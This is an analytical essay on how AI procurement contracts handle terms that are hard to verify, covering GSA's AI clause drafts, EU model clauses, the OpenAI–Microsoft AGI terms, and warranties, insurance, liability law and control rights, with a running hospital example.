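The March draft prohibited contractors from using government data to train or improve AI models. An agency could prove a breach with a marker planted in the data or an engineer's email, but it could hardly prove that no breach had occurred. GSA therefore added duties that produce records. The contractor had to log and justify each time a person looked at the data, and let the government see the log. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete the data and certify the deletion in writing.

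It is easy to prove that a log or certificate is missing. A deletion certificate doesn't show that the data is gone, but if the data turns up later, the agency has a signed statement that was false.

In June, GSA required contractors to delete all copies, backups and derivatives "securely and permanently". The Coalition, an association of government contractors, objected that cloud providers delete backups on fixed schedules, and that the law sometimes requires companies to keep records. A contractor that signed the certificate on the last day might well have made a false statement. The government could then have proved a breach, but not whether the contractor had been careless with data.

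Both drafts also required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, to help law enforcement. A buyer that might sue a year later, as the hospital does, needs the logs kept much longer.

The final text has a new definition of "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Suppose a log shows only that one office sent 4,000 prompts about a port between midnight and dawn. A rival government might learn a lot from the log, even without the prompts themselves. A judge can read the log and decide whether it reasonably supports such an inference. That takes judgment, but the judge has all the evidence, which is rarely true in a dispute about a model.

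### Neutrality

The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to provide a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas". In June, GSA made the duty stricter by removing the reference to efforts. It also prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

To prove that a model isn't neutral, an agency would need a set of questions, a neutral answer to each, and a limit on how far the model may stray from those answers. The drafts included none of these. The Coalition complained of "subjective, untestable criteria" and asked GSA to name an established evaluation method instead. It also objected to the requirement that the model "must be truthful", because every current model sometimes makes things up. Read literally, that requirement would be much easier to enforce than neutrality,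 since one wrong date would prove a breach, but every contractor would soon be in breach.

GSA removed most of this language from the final text. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". GSA could not drop the requirement completely because an executive order tells agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The clause no longer lists these principles, but contractors must still provide documents about how they test for them if the government asks.

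Verifiability explains a good part of this change, but not why GSA also dropped the ban on intentionally embedding partisan judgments. That ban was easier to enforce than the promise of neutrality. If a contractor had written "always favour the governing party" into a system prompt, the prompt would have been strong evidence of both the act and the intention. A drafter who cared only about proof would have kept the ban and dropped the promise. Some commenters worried instead that officials could use the terms to put political pressure on suppliers.

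Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final wording still leaves officials some room to compel a vendor to act, though less than before.

The final text requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A court would therefore examine what the contractor did, using test plans, internal emails and the practice of similar companies. A badly slanted answer would not be a breach if the contractor had made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

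One part of the sentence may be stricter than GSA intended. After the words about reasonable efforts, the sentence adds "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. In the June draft, those words described what the model must do, and they seem to be left over from editing. A court could read them in the final text as part of the duty to make reasonable efforts or as a separate, absolute duty. It would have to decide which before hearing any evidence about the model.

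### Deadlines

To prove that a notice was late, an agency needs to know when the contractor learned of the problem and when it sent the notice. If an engineer emailed a colleague on Monday morning that government files had gone to the wrong server, and the notice arrived by email on Friday afternoon, the two emails show both times.

The June duty to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours was easy to check but too broad to be useful. The Coalition pointed out that it would cover trivial paperwork errors and overwhelm contracting officers with notices. GSA limited the final duty to a "material violation", which saves work for both sides but makes a breach harder to prove, because they can now argue about what is material.

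All these deadlines depend on what the contractor knows, so a contractor that doesn't look for problems has less to report. A duty to check the logs every week, for example, would fix much of this, and an agency could easily prove that a contractor had skipped a check.

The duty to report harmful model changes is harder to check. The contractor must report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less accurate within seven days of identifying it. To prove a breach, the agency has to show that the model changed, that it got materially worse, and that the contractor identified this more than seven days before reporting it. A fingerprint of the weights could prove that the model changed, and emails could prove when the contractor identified the problem, but proving that the model got materially worse requires a test.

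Suppose the agency asks the model the same kind of factual question 2,000 times before an update and 2,000 times after it, and accuracy falls from 92 to 89 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons, so the agency can be fairly sure the model got worse. With 200 questions each time, chance alone would produce such a gap about 30 percent of the time. But even the larger test doesn't establish whether a drop of three percentage points is "material". The parties could have settled that by writing a threshold into the contract.

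The March draft would have made this comparison easier. It called for reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new models at the same time, for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before replacing a minor one. A similar period would have let the hospital compare the two models before its own March update.

The Coalition objected that a firm using another company's model often learns of a change only if that company publishes release notes. Without those notes, the firm can't even observe the change. If it were liable anyway, it would in effect be insuring the government against the model supplier's decisions.

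### Signatures and best efforts

In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for compliance by every company that provided or operated the AI system. In June, it required due diligence instead. The contractor could show this by passing the clause's requirements down to those companies in its own contracts, or by getting an attestation from each. (An attestation here is a statement from an authorised person at the company. It has nothing to do with the hardware-signed kind.)

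A contractor that has neither document has not shown due diligence in either of these ways. But its supplier may still train on government data even if it has both, because the attestation proves only that someone signed it.

According to the Coalition, even the signatures would have been hard to get, because the major model providers don't negotiate their standard terms or write attestations for individual customers. It wanted GSA to accept published security certificates instead, or to negotiate with the main providers itself and give contractors a list of approved ones. The second idea is promising because the federal government might be able to get a large developer to sign, which a small contractor can't do.

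Wiley reports that contractors must now use best efforts in their due diligence and show compliance through terms passed down to suppliers, attestations and records of their checks. Lawyers often treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "reasonable efforts", but courts have not agreed on how much more. However strict the standard is, the evidence is paperwork about the contractor's conduct, so an agency could show that the contractor never asked where its supplier stored data, or ignored a warning, without learning anything about the model.

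GSA also changed the clause so that only subcontractors that handle government data must accept its requirements. Will reports that Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change helps with proof because data transfers leave records, but Nvidia also had an obvious commercial interest in it because it publishes open models.

GSA's changes to its rules on foreign AI show even more clearly that it wasn't simply removing what it couldn't verify. The March draft banned foreign AI systems and components outright. Kramarczyk and Robbins, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, list this ban among the features that drew heavy criticism, because it covered even open-source data and research. Tracing every component would have been difficult, but a court can usually find out which company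 released a model and where that company is based. GSA still narrowed the requirements. Under the final text, contractors don't have to pass down rules on origin and foreign control for fully open models, which are released with their code and data as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights.

### Tests that the government runs

Under the March draft, the government could test the working system at any time with its own automated benchmarks, and the contractor had to provide the tools to do so. The government didn't have to reveal the questions. The final text keeps the right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

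These terms make it hard for the contractor to prepare a special copy or train the model on the questions. But if the government wants to rely on a bad score in court, it will probably have to show the contractor the questions, and then it will need new ones for later tests. The March draft also set no passing score, so a result of 71 percent on an unnamed benchmark would not by itself breach the contract.

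"Unsolicited ideological content" is at least narrower than neutrality, because a reviewer can compare what the user asked with what the model added. The reviewer still has to decide what is ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that it "could mean very different things to different people".

The government may not need to win that argument, because it can now suspend use of the model at any time. Both drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Officials who distrust a model can now stop using it without proving that anything is wrong with it. This is a right to decide of the kind Grossman and Hart studied. But a contractor with a good model can lose business because of an official's mistaken suspicion. Claims for money still need proof. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the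 June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

### Why parties write vague terms

Scott and Triantis explain vague terms as a way to move costs from drafting to litigation. Suppose a precise test of objectivity would cost $400,000 to develop and would prevent disputes about the term, while "reasonable efforts" would cost $20,000 to negotiate but a dispute about it would cost $1.5 million. For a single contract, the precise test is worth its price only if the chance of a dispute is above about 25 percent. Most contracts have a much lower chance of dispute, so the vague term is usually cheaper.

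Vague contract terms also let a judge use hindsight. Nobody in 2026 can list the failures that will matter in 2029, but a judge in 2029 will know which failure occurred and can choose the facts that best show whether the contractor behaved reasonably. The parties can guide that choice by adding a few precise terms or by deciding in advance who has the burden of proof. For example, they could agree that a contractor with no record of its tests must prove that it made reasonable efforts.

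Drafting costs don't explain GSA's wording well, though, because GSA will reuse the clause in many contracts. If 1,000 contracts include it and one in a hundred leads to a dispute, disputes over the vague version would cost $15 million, while the precise version would still cost $400,000 to write. On these numbers, GSA should have paid for the test. It probably had no test to buy, because nobody has a measure of objectivity that Palantir, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the White House would all accept, and spending more on drafting wouldn't produce one.

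A judge in 2029 can decide with hindsight which facts matter, but can use only those that somebody recorded in 2026. A vague promise about a model therefore works best when the contract also sets precise duties to keep logs, old outputs and test results.

### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can attach a set of voluntary model clauses to their AI contracts. The March 2025 update has a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses don't cover liability, payment or intellectual property, which the parties have to settle elsewhere in the contract.

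| Subject | What the full EU version requires of the supplier | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Whether the supplier documented its data; experts would argue about "representative" |
| Transparency | A system that the buyer can reasonably understand, and help with explaining individual decisions | Whether the supplier provided instructions and answered requests |
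| Audit | Cooperation with audits by the buyer or someone it appoints | Whether the supplier opened its records |

The European clauses focus on how the supplier built and documented the system, while GSA focused on who may handle the government's data. The European audit right is broader than GSA's automated tests because an auditor can look for the cause of bad answers as well as count them.

The model clauses' most useful feature is a set of annexes for the parties to fill in, including the system's purpose, its datasets and its required level of accuracy. A court would have little basis for checking "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the buyer can give it a number and a method by writing "at most one omitted drug allergy per 1,000 notes, on notes drawn at random by the auditor" into the annex. If the buyer leaves the annex blank or copies the supplier's brochure into it, the clause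 is about as vague as GSA's. The model clauses therefore save the buyer some legal drafting, but the buyer still has to do the harder work of deciding what to measure.

### "AGI" in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI used a much vaguer term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), on which billions of dollars depended. The agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply that description, a court would have had to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether a system outperforms a human if it is faster but makes stranger mistakes.

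In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profits, but profits reflect OpenAI's business more than the abilities of its models. A fairly ordinary model with a billion subscribers might meet the definition even if a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away never did. The word "could" also makes the definition harder to verify, because somebody has to forecast profits that OpenAI hasn't yet made.

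In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

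The panel made the term enforceable without making it clearer. A court can't easily decide whether a system is AGI, but it can find out whether a panel voted that it was. The announcement did not name the experts or the test they would use, so the companies could now disagree about who should be on the panel instead. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until the panel confirmed AGI, each year of delay would cost OpenAI $5 billion and earn Microsoft the same amount, so each company would have wanted experts whose view of intelligence favored its side.

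The companies removed much of this problem in April 2026. Under their amended agreement, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The panel's opinion no longer determines when the payments end, so a court can now settle that question from the date and the accounts, without needing a theory of intelligence.

### Events, documents and models

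OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a contract term that depended on a fact about a model with one that depended on a panel's decision, and then with one that depended on a date. GSA moved partly in the same direction. Its final text replaces the June draft's unqualified promise that the model would be neutral and truthful with a promise about the contractor's efforts. GSA's firmest terms concern events and documents, such as a notice within 72 hours or a signed attestation.

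Some terms combine a condition that is easy to check with one that is harder. Any court can apply the seven-day deadline for reporting a harmful update, but only once somebody has shown that the update was harmful. A buyer can strengthen such a term by tying the notice to an event, such as any change to the weights, harmful or not. The buyer could then run its own tests.

As Holmström and Milgrom's work predicts, a contractor bound by terms about procedure can spend its safety budget on attestations, logs and punctual notices, and end up with a complete file for a model that gives dangerous answers. The agency would then have trouble proving a lack of effort, because the file is the evidence of effort.

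The March draft also left out a promise about the model that would have been fairly easy to check. Contractors had to disclose the AI systems they used, and the system had to report which model it had routed a request to and why. But the contractor or its supplier would have produced those reports, and the draft didn't require a fingerprint of the weights or a hardware-signed record of what ran. An agency that suspected an unannounced switch to a cheaper model would have had only the supplier's own account, much like the hospital with its "version X".

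## What protects a buyer when the behaviour cannot be observed?

A hospital that has only the supplier's word that it is getting version X can still protect itself in case something goes wrong. It can require the supplier to pay for failures, buy insurance, rely on laws that shift the burden of proof, or keep the ability to leave. These protections work without anyone inspecting the model, though somebody usually has to notice a problem.

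### Paying when something visibly fails

It is hard to prove that a manufacturer built a car badly, but anyone can see when the car breaks down. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a promise to pay for the breakdown can replace proof of the quality. (This is the same Sanford Grossman who worked on ownership with Hart.)

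Suppose the hospital's summaries are worth $3 million a year if all goes well and $1 million if there is a serious incident that everyone can see. A good model has a 1 percent chance of such an incident in a given year and a poor one has a 10 percent chance, and only the supplier knows which it is selling. Under a full warranty, the supplier pays the hospital $2 million after an incident. The hospital then gets $3 million whether or not there is an incident, so it doesn't need to know how good the model is. The warranty costs the supplier an average of $20,000 a year if the model is good and $200,000 if it is poor.

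In 1977, Michael Spence used this difference in cost to explain how warranties signal quality. Sellers of better products offer more cover because it costs them less, and buyers learn from experience that better products come with better warranties.

Grossman considered a single seller whose product is too new for anyone to have that experience. Suppose the supplier offers the service without a warranty for $2.9 million. The supplier of a good model could have charged $3 million with a full warranty and kept $2.98 million on average, so it has no reason to offer the service for $2.9 million without one. The supplier of a poor model would keep only $2.8 million with a full warranty, so it does have a reason. The hospital should therefore conclude that the model is poor and refuse the offer, even though a good model without a warranty would be worth $2.98 million to it.

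In Grossman's model, every seller therefore offers a full warranty, whatever the quality of its product. The warranty protects the buyer even though, unlike the warranty in Spence's model, it doesn't reveal the quality.

### What silence reveals

Grossman also considered qualities that a seller can prove for free. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer assumes there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

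The hospital can use this reasoning if it asks narrow questions whose answers the supplier can prove at little expense. If the supplier has a signed result from the drug-allergy test and won't show it, the hospital should assume that the result was bad. The inference is much weaker if the supplier may never have run the test, or if proof is expensive, since Grossman warns that his result fails when disclosure is costly. For example, Ansari found that none of the four big vendors documented attested inference, so the hospital shouldn't read much into a supplier's failure to offer it.

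### Why warranties work badly for AI

A warranty pays out only if someone notices the failure. When a summary leaves out an allergy, a doctor may catch the omission, or the patient may get worse without anyone connecting it to the summary. If only one serious incident in twenty comes to light, the $2 million warranty costs the good supplier $1,000 a year and the poor one $10,000. The poor supplier can then match the good one's warranty for $9,000 a year more than the good one pays. Restoring the original difference would require a $40 million payout. Buyers who notice a failure but don't claim weaken the signal in the same way. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) examines this problem.

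Harm that appears late can also fall outside the warranty period. Ross and Cooper (1986), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, tried to explain why a typical warranty is much shorter than the life of the product it covers.

Even when everyone can see the harm, they may not agree on its cause. The hospital could avoid that argument by having the supplier pay for every serious drug reaction, whatever caused it. But if the hospital has 40 such reactions a year anyway and a poor model adds two, the supplier of a perfect model would pay for 40 and the supplier of a poor one for 42. Nearly all the money would be for reactions the supplier can't affect.

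The hospital's behaviour matters too, since it writes prompts, sets up filters and decides whether doctors check the summaries. Cooper and Ross's *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985) analyses products whose performance depends on both the buyer and the seller. A generous warranty makes the seller more careful and the buyer less careful, and a limited one does the opposite.

Suppose a serious incident costs $2 million. Testing by the supplier would cut its probability by two percentage points, and so would checking by the hospital. Each precaution costs $30,000 and reduces the expected loss by $40,000, so both are worth taking. The supplier will test only if the warranty pays at least $1.5 million, because 2 percent of that is $30,000. For the same reason, the hospital will check only if it bears at least $1.5 million of the loss itself, so the warranty can pay at most $500,000.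 No payout gives both of them enough reason to act. If each precaution cost only $15,000, any payout between $750,000 and $1.25 million would work.

Finally, the supplier may not have the money to pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 million, and the chance of one each year is one in 1,000 with a good model and one in 100 with a poor one. A full warranty should cost the supplier of the poor model $4.5 million a year more, on average, than the supplier of the good one. If each supplier has assets of only $5 million and would go bankrupt after a disaster, the difference is only $45,000 a year. A start-up of that size that promises $500 million therefore gives the hospital almost no information about its model.

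*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) studies a related case, in which users of a product injure others and can't afford to pay for the harm. Such users take too few precautions. When the users are all alike, the best rule makes them pay first and has the manufacturer pay whatever they can't. If a small company built the hospital's tool on a large developer's model, a similar rule would make the developer pay the part of a claim that the company couldn't.

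### What the developers' standard terms offer

The leading developers have not offered to take on that role. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires the customer to cover third parties' claims about applications the customer has built. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, the newer version still limits damages to a year's fees. The table compares the May 2025 agreement and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

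| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the service performs | "As is", with no promise that output is "accurate, complete or error-free" | Will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation"; no promise of accuracy |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' copyright claims | Covered without a limit, including claims about training data | Covered without a limit, including claims about output |
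| Checking the output | The customer's job | The customer's job |

OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but under its service terms, none of its services is meant for diagnosing or treating illness. If a hospital sued over a missed allergy, OpenAI would probably cite that term in its defence.

If the hospital pays $200,000 a year, the amount it can recover is normally capped at $200,000. Under the enforcement condition, if an audit catches half of all breaches and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a penalty of that size can enforce at most $90,000 of safety work. The cap is less of a problem when a fault affects every customer, because a developer with 1,000 such customers could owe $200 million in total if they could all prove their claims.

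OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct might lift the liability cap if a hospital was secretly switched to a cheaper model, but the hospital would have to prove that the supplier made the switch deliberately. Anthropic's terms list no such exception. They apply only as far as the law allows, though, and California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud.

### Why developers cover copyright but not behaviour

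By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had promised some protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, according to Mondaq. Google Cloud offered one protection against claims about its training data and another against claims about what its models generate.

Verifiability seems an obvious explanation. A copyright indemnity pays when an outsider sues and wins or settles, and everyone can read the judgment or the settlement. The customer never has to find out what was in the training data, because the copyright owner has to argue that point. A warranty that summaries will be accurate has no comparable event to trigger payment.

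The main rival explanation is correlated risk, meaning that one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. But copyright claims can be correlated too, since a single ruling against a developer's training methods could expose all its customers. Comparing a few common promises helps to tell the explanations apart.

| Promise | Can the customer check it? | Could one failure affect many customers? | Who controls the outcome? | Do suppliers offer it? |
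|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service will be available 99.9 percent of the time | Yes | Yes | Mostly the supplier | Often, with small refunds |
| We will cover copyright claims | Yes | Yes | Mostly the supplier | Yes |
| We will not train on your data | Hardly | Yes | The supplier | Yes |
| The output will be accurate | Only by grading samples | Yes | Supplier and customer | Rarely |

Correlated risk is present in all four rows, so it can't explain why suppliers make some promises and avoid others. Verifiability does better but fails on the third row, where Anthropic promises not to train on customers' content even though a customer could hardly ever prove a breach. The supplier's control over the outcome fits all four rows. Suppliers promise what they can ensure themselves and avoid promises they could break while doing their best.

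The exclusions from the copyright indemnities support this. OpenAI won't pay if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features, which directly addresses Cooper and Ross's problem. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's own inputs or changes, and keeps control of the legal defence.

Four promises are too few to settle what explains the pattern. Copyright owners mostly sue developers anyway, so protecting customers too may cost developers little more, while a patient's death could cost millions. Competition probably mattered too. Once Microsoft and Google had offered protection, a developer that stayed silent would have looked as if it had something to hide, much as Grossman's theory predicts. So verifiability explains part of the pattern, but while the hospital controls the prompts, a cheap way to grade summaries wouldn't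 be enough to get a supplier to guarantee them.

### Insurance

An insurer could pay the losses that the supplier won't. Ordinary liability insurance pays after an injury or a claim against the hospital, so the hospital doesn't have to prove anything about the model's quality. Newer policies pay based on the model's measured performance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems for several years, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a model does much worse than it did in an initial assessment. A hospital with such a policy might collect if accuracy fell from 95 to 80 percent, but a model that was dangerous from the start and stayed that way would never trigger a payment.

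Ordinary insurance policies are losing some of their cover for AI. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, if it arises out of generative AI. A broader form also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

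The forms define generative AI as a learning system trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That plainly includes a tool that summarises notes. Claims about treatment usually fall under a hospital's professional liability policy, which these forms don't change. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies too.

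In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes about the new exclusions. Suppose a nurse reads the model's summary, which leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and gives the patient penicillin even though the allergy is on the patient's wristband. To recover money from the supplier, the hospital has to argue that the model caused the injury. To recover from an insurer whose policy has an AI exclusion, it has to argue that the injury didn't arise out of the model, and it could easily lose both arguments.

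Policies that don't mention AI also leave room for disputes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found most insurers' wording doesn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers discovered that old policies might cover hacking and then introduced exclusions and separate cyber policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported in October that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad AI exclusions. It isn't yet clear how many will, but the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication, according to a comment quoted by Insurance News.

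Correlated risk explains insurers' caution much better than it explains developers'. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million a year, but once a century, on average, the insurer owes $1 billion. It has to charge for holding that much capital or exclude the risk.

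Insurers also lack evidence. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally also says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is right, an insurer won't learn much about a model from the usual questionnaire about passwords and backups. Kenneally's company sells the kind of evidence that would replace the questionnaire, so the 92 percent figure may need independent confirmation.

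To set a fair premium, an insurer would want test results for the model, records of past incidents, details of how the hospital checks the summaries, and the number of the insurer's other clients that use the same model. Without these, it must charge everyone a similar price, and the hospital with the safest supplier pays too much. Grossman noticed this problem in 1981. People can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm, so the price of the insurance doesn't depend on how good the alarm is.

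### Making the supplier do the proving

Legislators can help where the evidence is in the supplier's hands. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in four ways:

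1. Disclosure. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
2. Presumed defect. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
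3. Presumed cause. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. Difficult cases. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The presumption against a company that withholds evidence turns Grossman's inference from silence into a legal rule.

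For example, a patient might have a severe reaction after a summary omits a penicillin allergy. With the note, the summary and the medical records, the patient has a plausible claim and can ask for the supplier's test results and incident reports. If the supplier disobeys a court order to produce them, it has to prove that its product was not defective. The cap in its contract with the hospital doesn't limit the patient's claim, because the directive bars companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

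The directive helps the hospital much less. Only individuals can claim in their own right, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The hospital can't use the directive to recover its fees or the cost of correcting its records. If it compensates the patient, it may be able to take over the patient's claim where national law allows. If it has substantially modified the tool, for example by retraining it, it might even count as a manufacturer.

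How much the fourth rule helps depends on the country. German courts normally require a judge to be practically certain of a fact, so a claimant there benefits from having to prove only that a defect is "likely". The rule may change little where claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not.

In many member states, a company can escape liability for a defect by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover it. A supplier whose model turned out to contain a well-hidden backdoor could support this defence with strong theorems about how hard such backdoors are to detect.

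### Keeping the power to act

Control rights, like the US government's new right to suspend a model, let the hospital act on a suspicion without first persuading a judge. The table lists control rights the hospital could ask for, along with two financial arrangements that don't depend on control.

| Protection | What it protects against | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a fixed version | An update that makes the summaries worse | Faults already in the version |
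| Suspending use at once | Further harm after the first warning | Harm already done, or the loss of the service |
| Withdrawing or switching | Price rises and declining quality | Faults that the next model shares |
| Escrow | The supplier's bankruptcy or withdrawal | A bad model |
| A bond | A supplier that can't or won't pay | A lack of proof |
| Repeat business | Bad service that the hospital notices but can't prove | Faults that nobody notices |

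Staying on one version of the model would have prevented the trouble with the March update, although a dishonest supplier could still change the model secretly. Old faults would also remain, so the hospital should be able to accept an urgent security fix without accepting other changes.

Standard terms give much of this control to the supplier. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for several reasons, including a material increase in its costs, and accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also end the contract with 30 days' notice, while the customer can leave at any time. A hospital that depends on the service needs a longer notice period and a way to work without the service.

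OpenAI's customers can withdraw if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but only within five business days of being told. If the hospital wanted to grade 2,000 new summaries before deciding, at five minutes each, it would need four doctors working full time all week. Leaving could also be expensive, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made any unpaid minimum commitment due immediately when a contract ended, unless the customer had ended it for cause.

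Switching is quicker if the hospital already has a second supplier, keeps its prompts and test notes in a form that both suppliers can use, and pays to try the second service occasionally. This also makes it harder for the first supplier to exploit the hospital's dependence when the contract comes up for renewal. The hospital should ask which underlying model each supplier uses, since two products built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

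In escrow, a neutral party holds the weights and software and releases them to the buyer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt, which a court can easily verify. A fingerprint can show that the right weights were deposited, but the hospital would still need computers and engineers to run them. The developer of a leading model is unlikely to hand its weights to anyone, so escrow is more realistic for a small fine-tuned model.

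A bond is money that the supplier deposits in advance and loses if an agreed judge finds a breach. It ensures that the supplier that has promised $500 million but owns $5 million can pay at least the amount deposited. With the 50 percent audit, enforcing $1 million of safety work requires a bond of about $2.2 million. If the supplier could have earned 8 percent on that money, the bond costs it about $180,000 a year. The parties might give part of a forfeited bond to someone other than the hospital, to avoid rewarding the hospital for false alarms.

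Repeat business can protect a buyer without a court's involvement. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies how the prospect of future sales can keep a seller honest. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model: buyers pay more than the product costs to make, and sellers maintain its quality to keep earning that profit.

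Suppose the supplier makes $200,000 a year from an honest service and could save another $300,000 a year by secretly using a cheaper model. It values a dollar next year at 1/1.1 of a dollar today, and the hospital leaves for good if it notices the switch. If the hospital notices with probability *q* each year, the supplier stays honest when

200,000 / (1 − 1/1.1) ≥ 500,000 / (1 − (1 − *q*)/1.1).

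This holds when *q* is at least 15 percent. The hospital doesn't have to prove anything, and its suspicion can rest on evidence that a court would reject, such as the opinion of its most experienced doctor. If dissatisfied doctors talk to other hospitals, the supplier has more to lose, so a smaller chance of discovery is enough.

This threat works only if the hospital is free to leave and the supplier has profits worth protecting. A buyer that bargains the price down to cost removes the supplier's reason to be honest. The threat is also weaker when the supplier expects to close or to abandon the product, and it doesn't protect against a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about.
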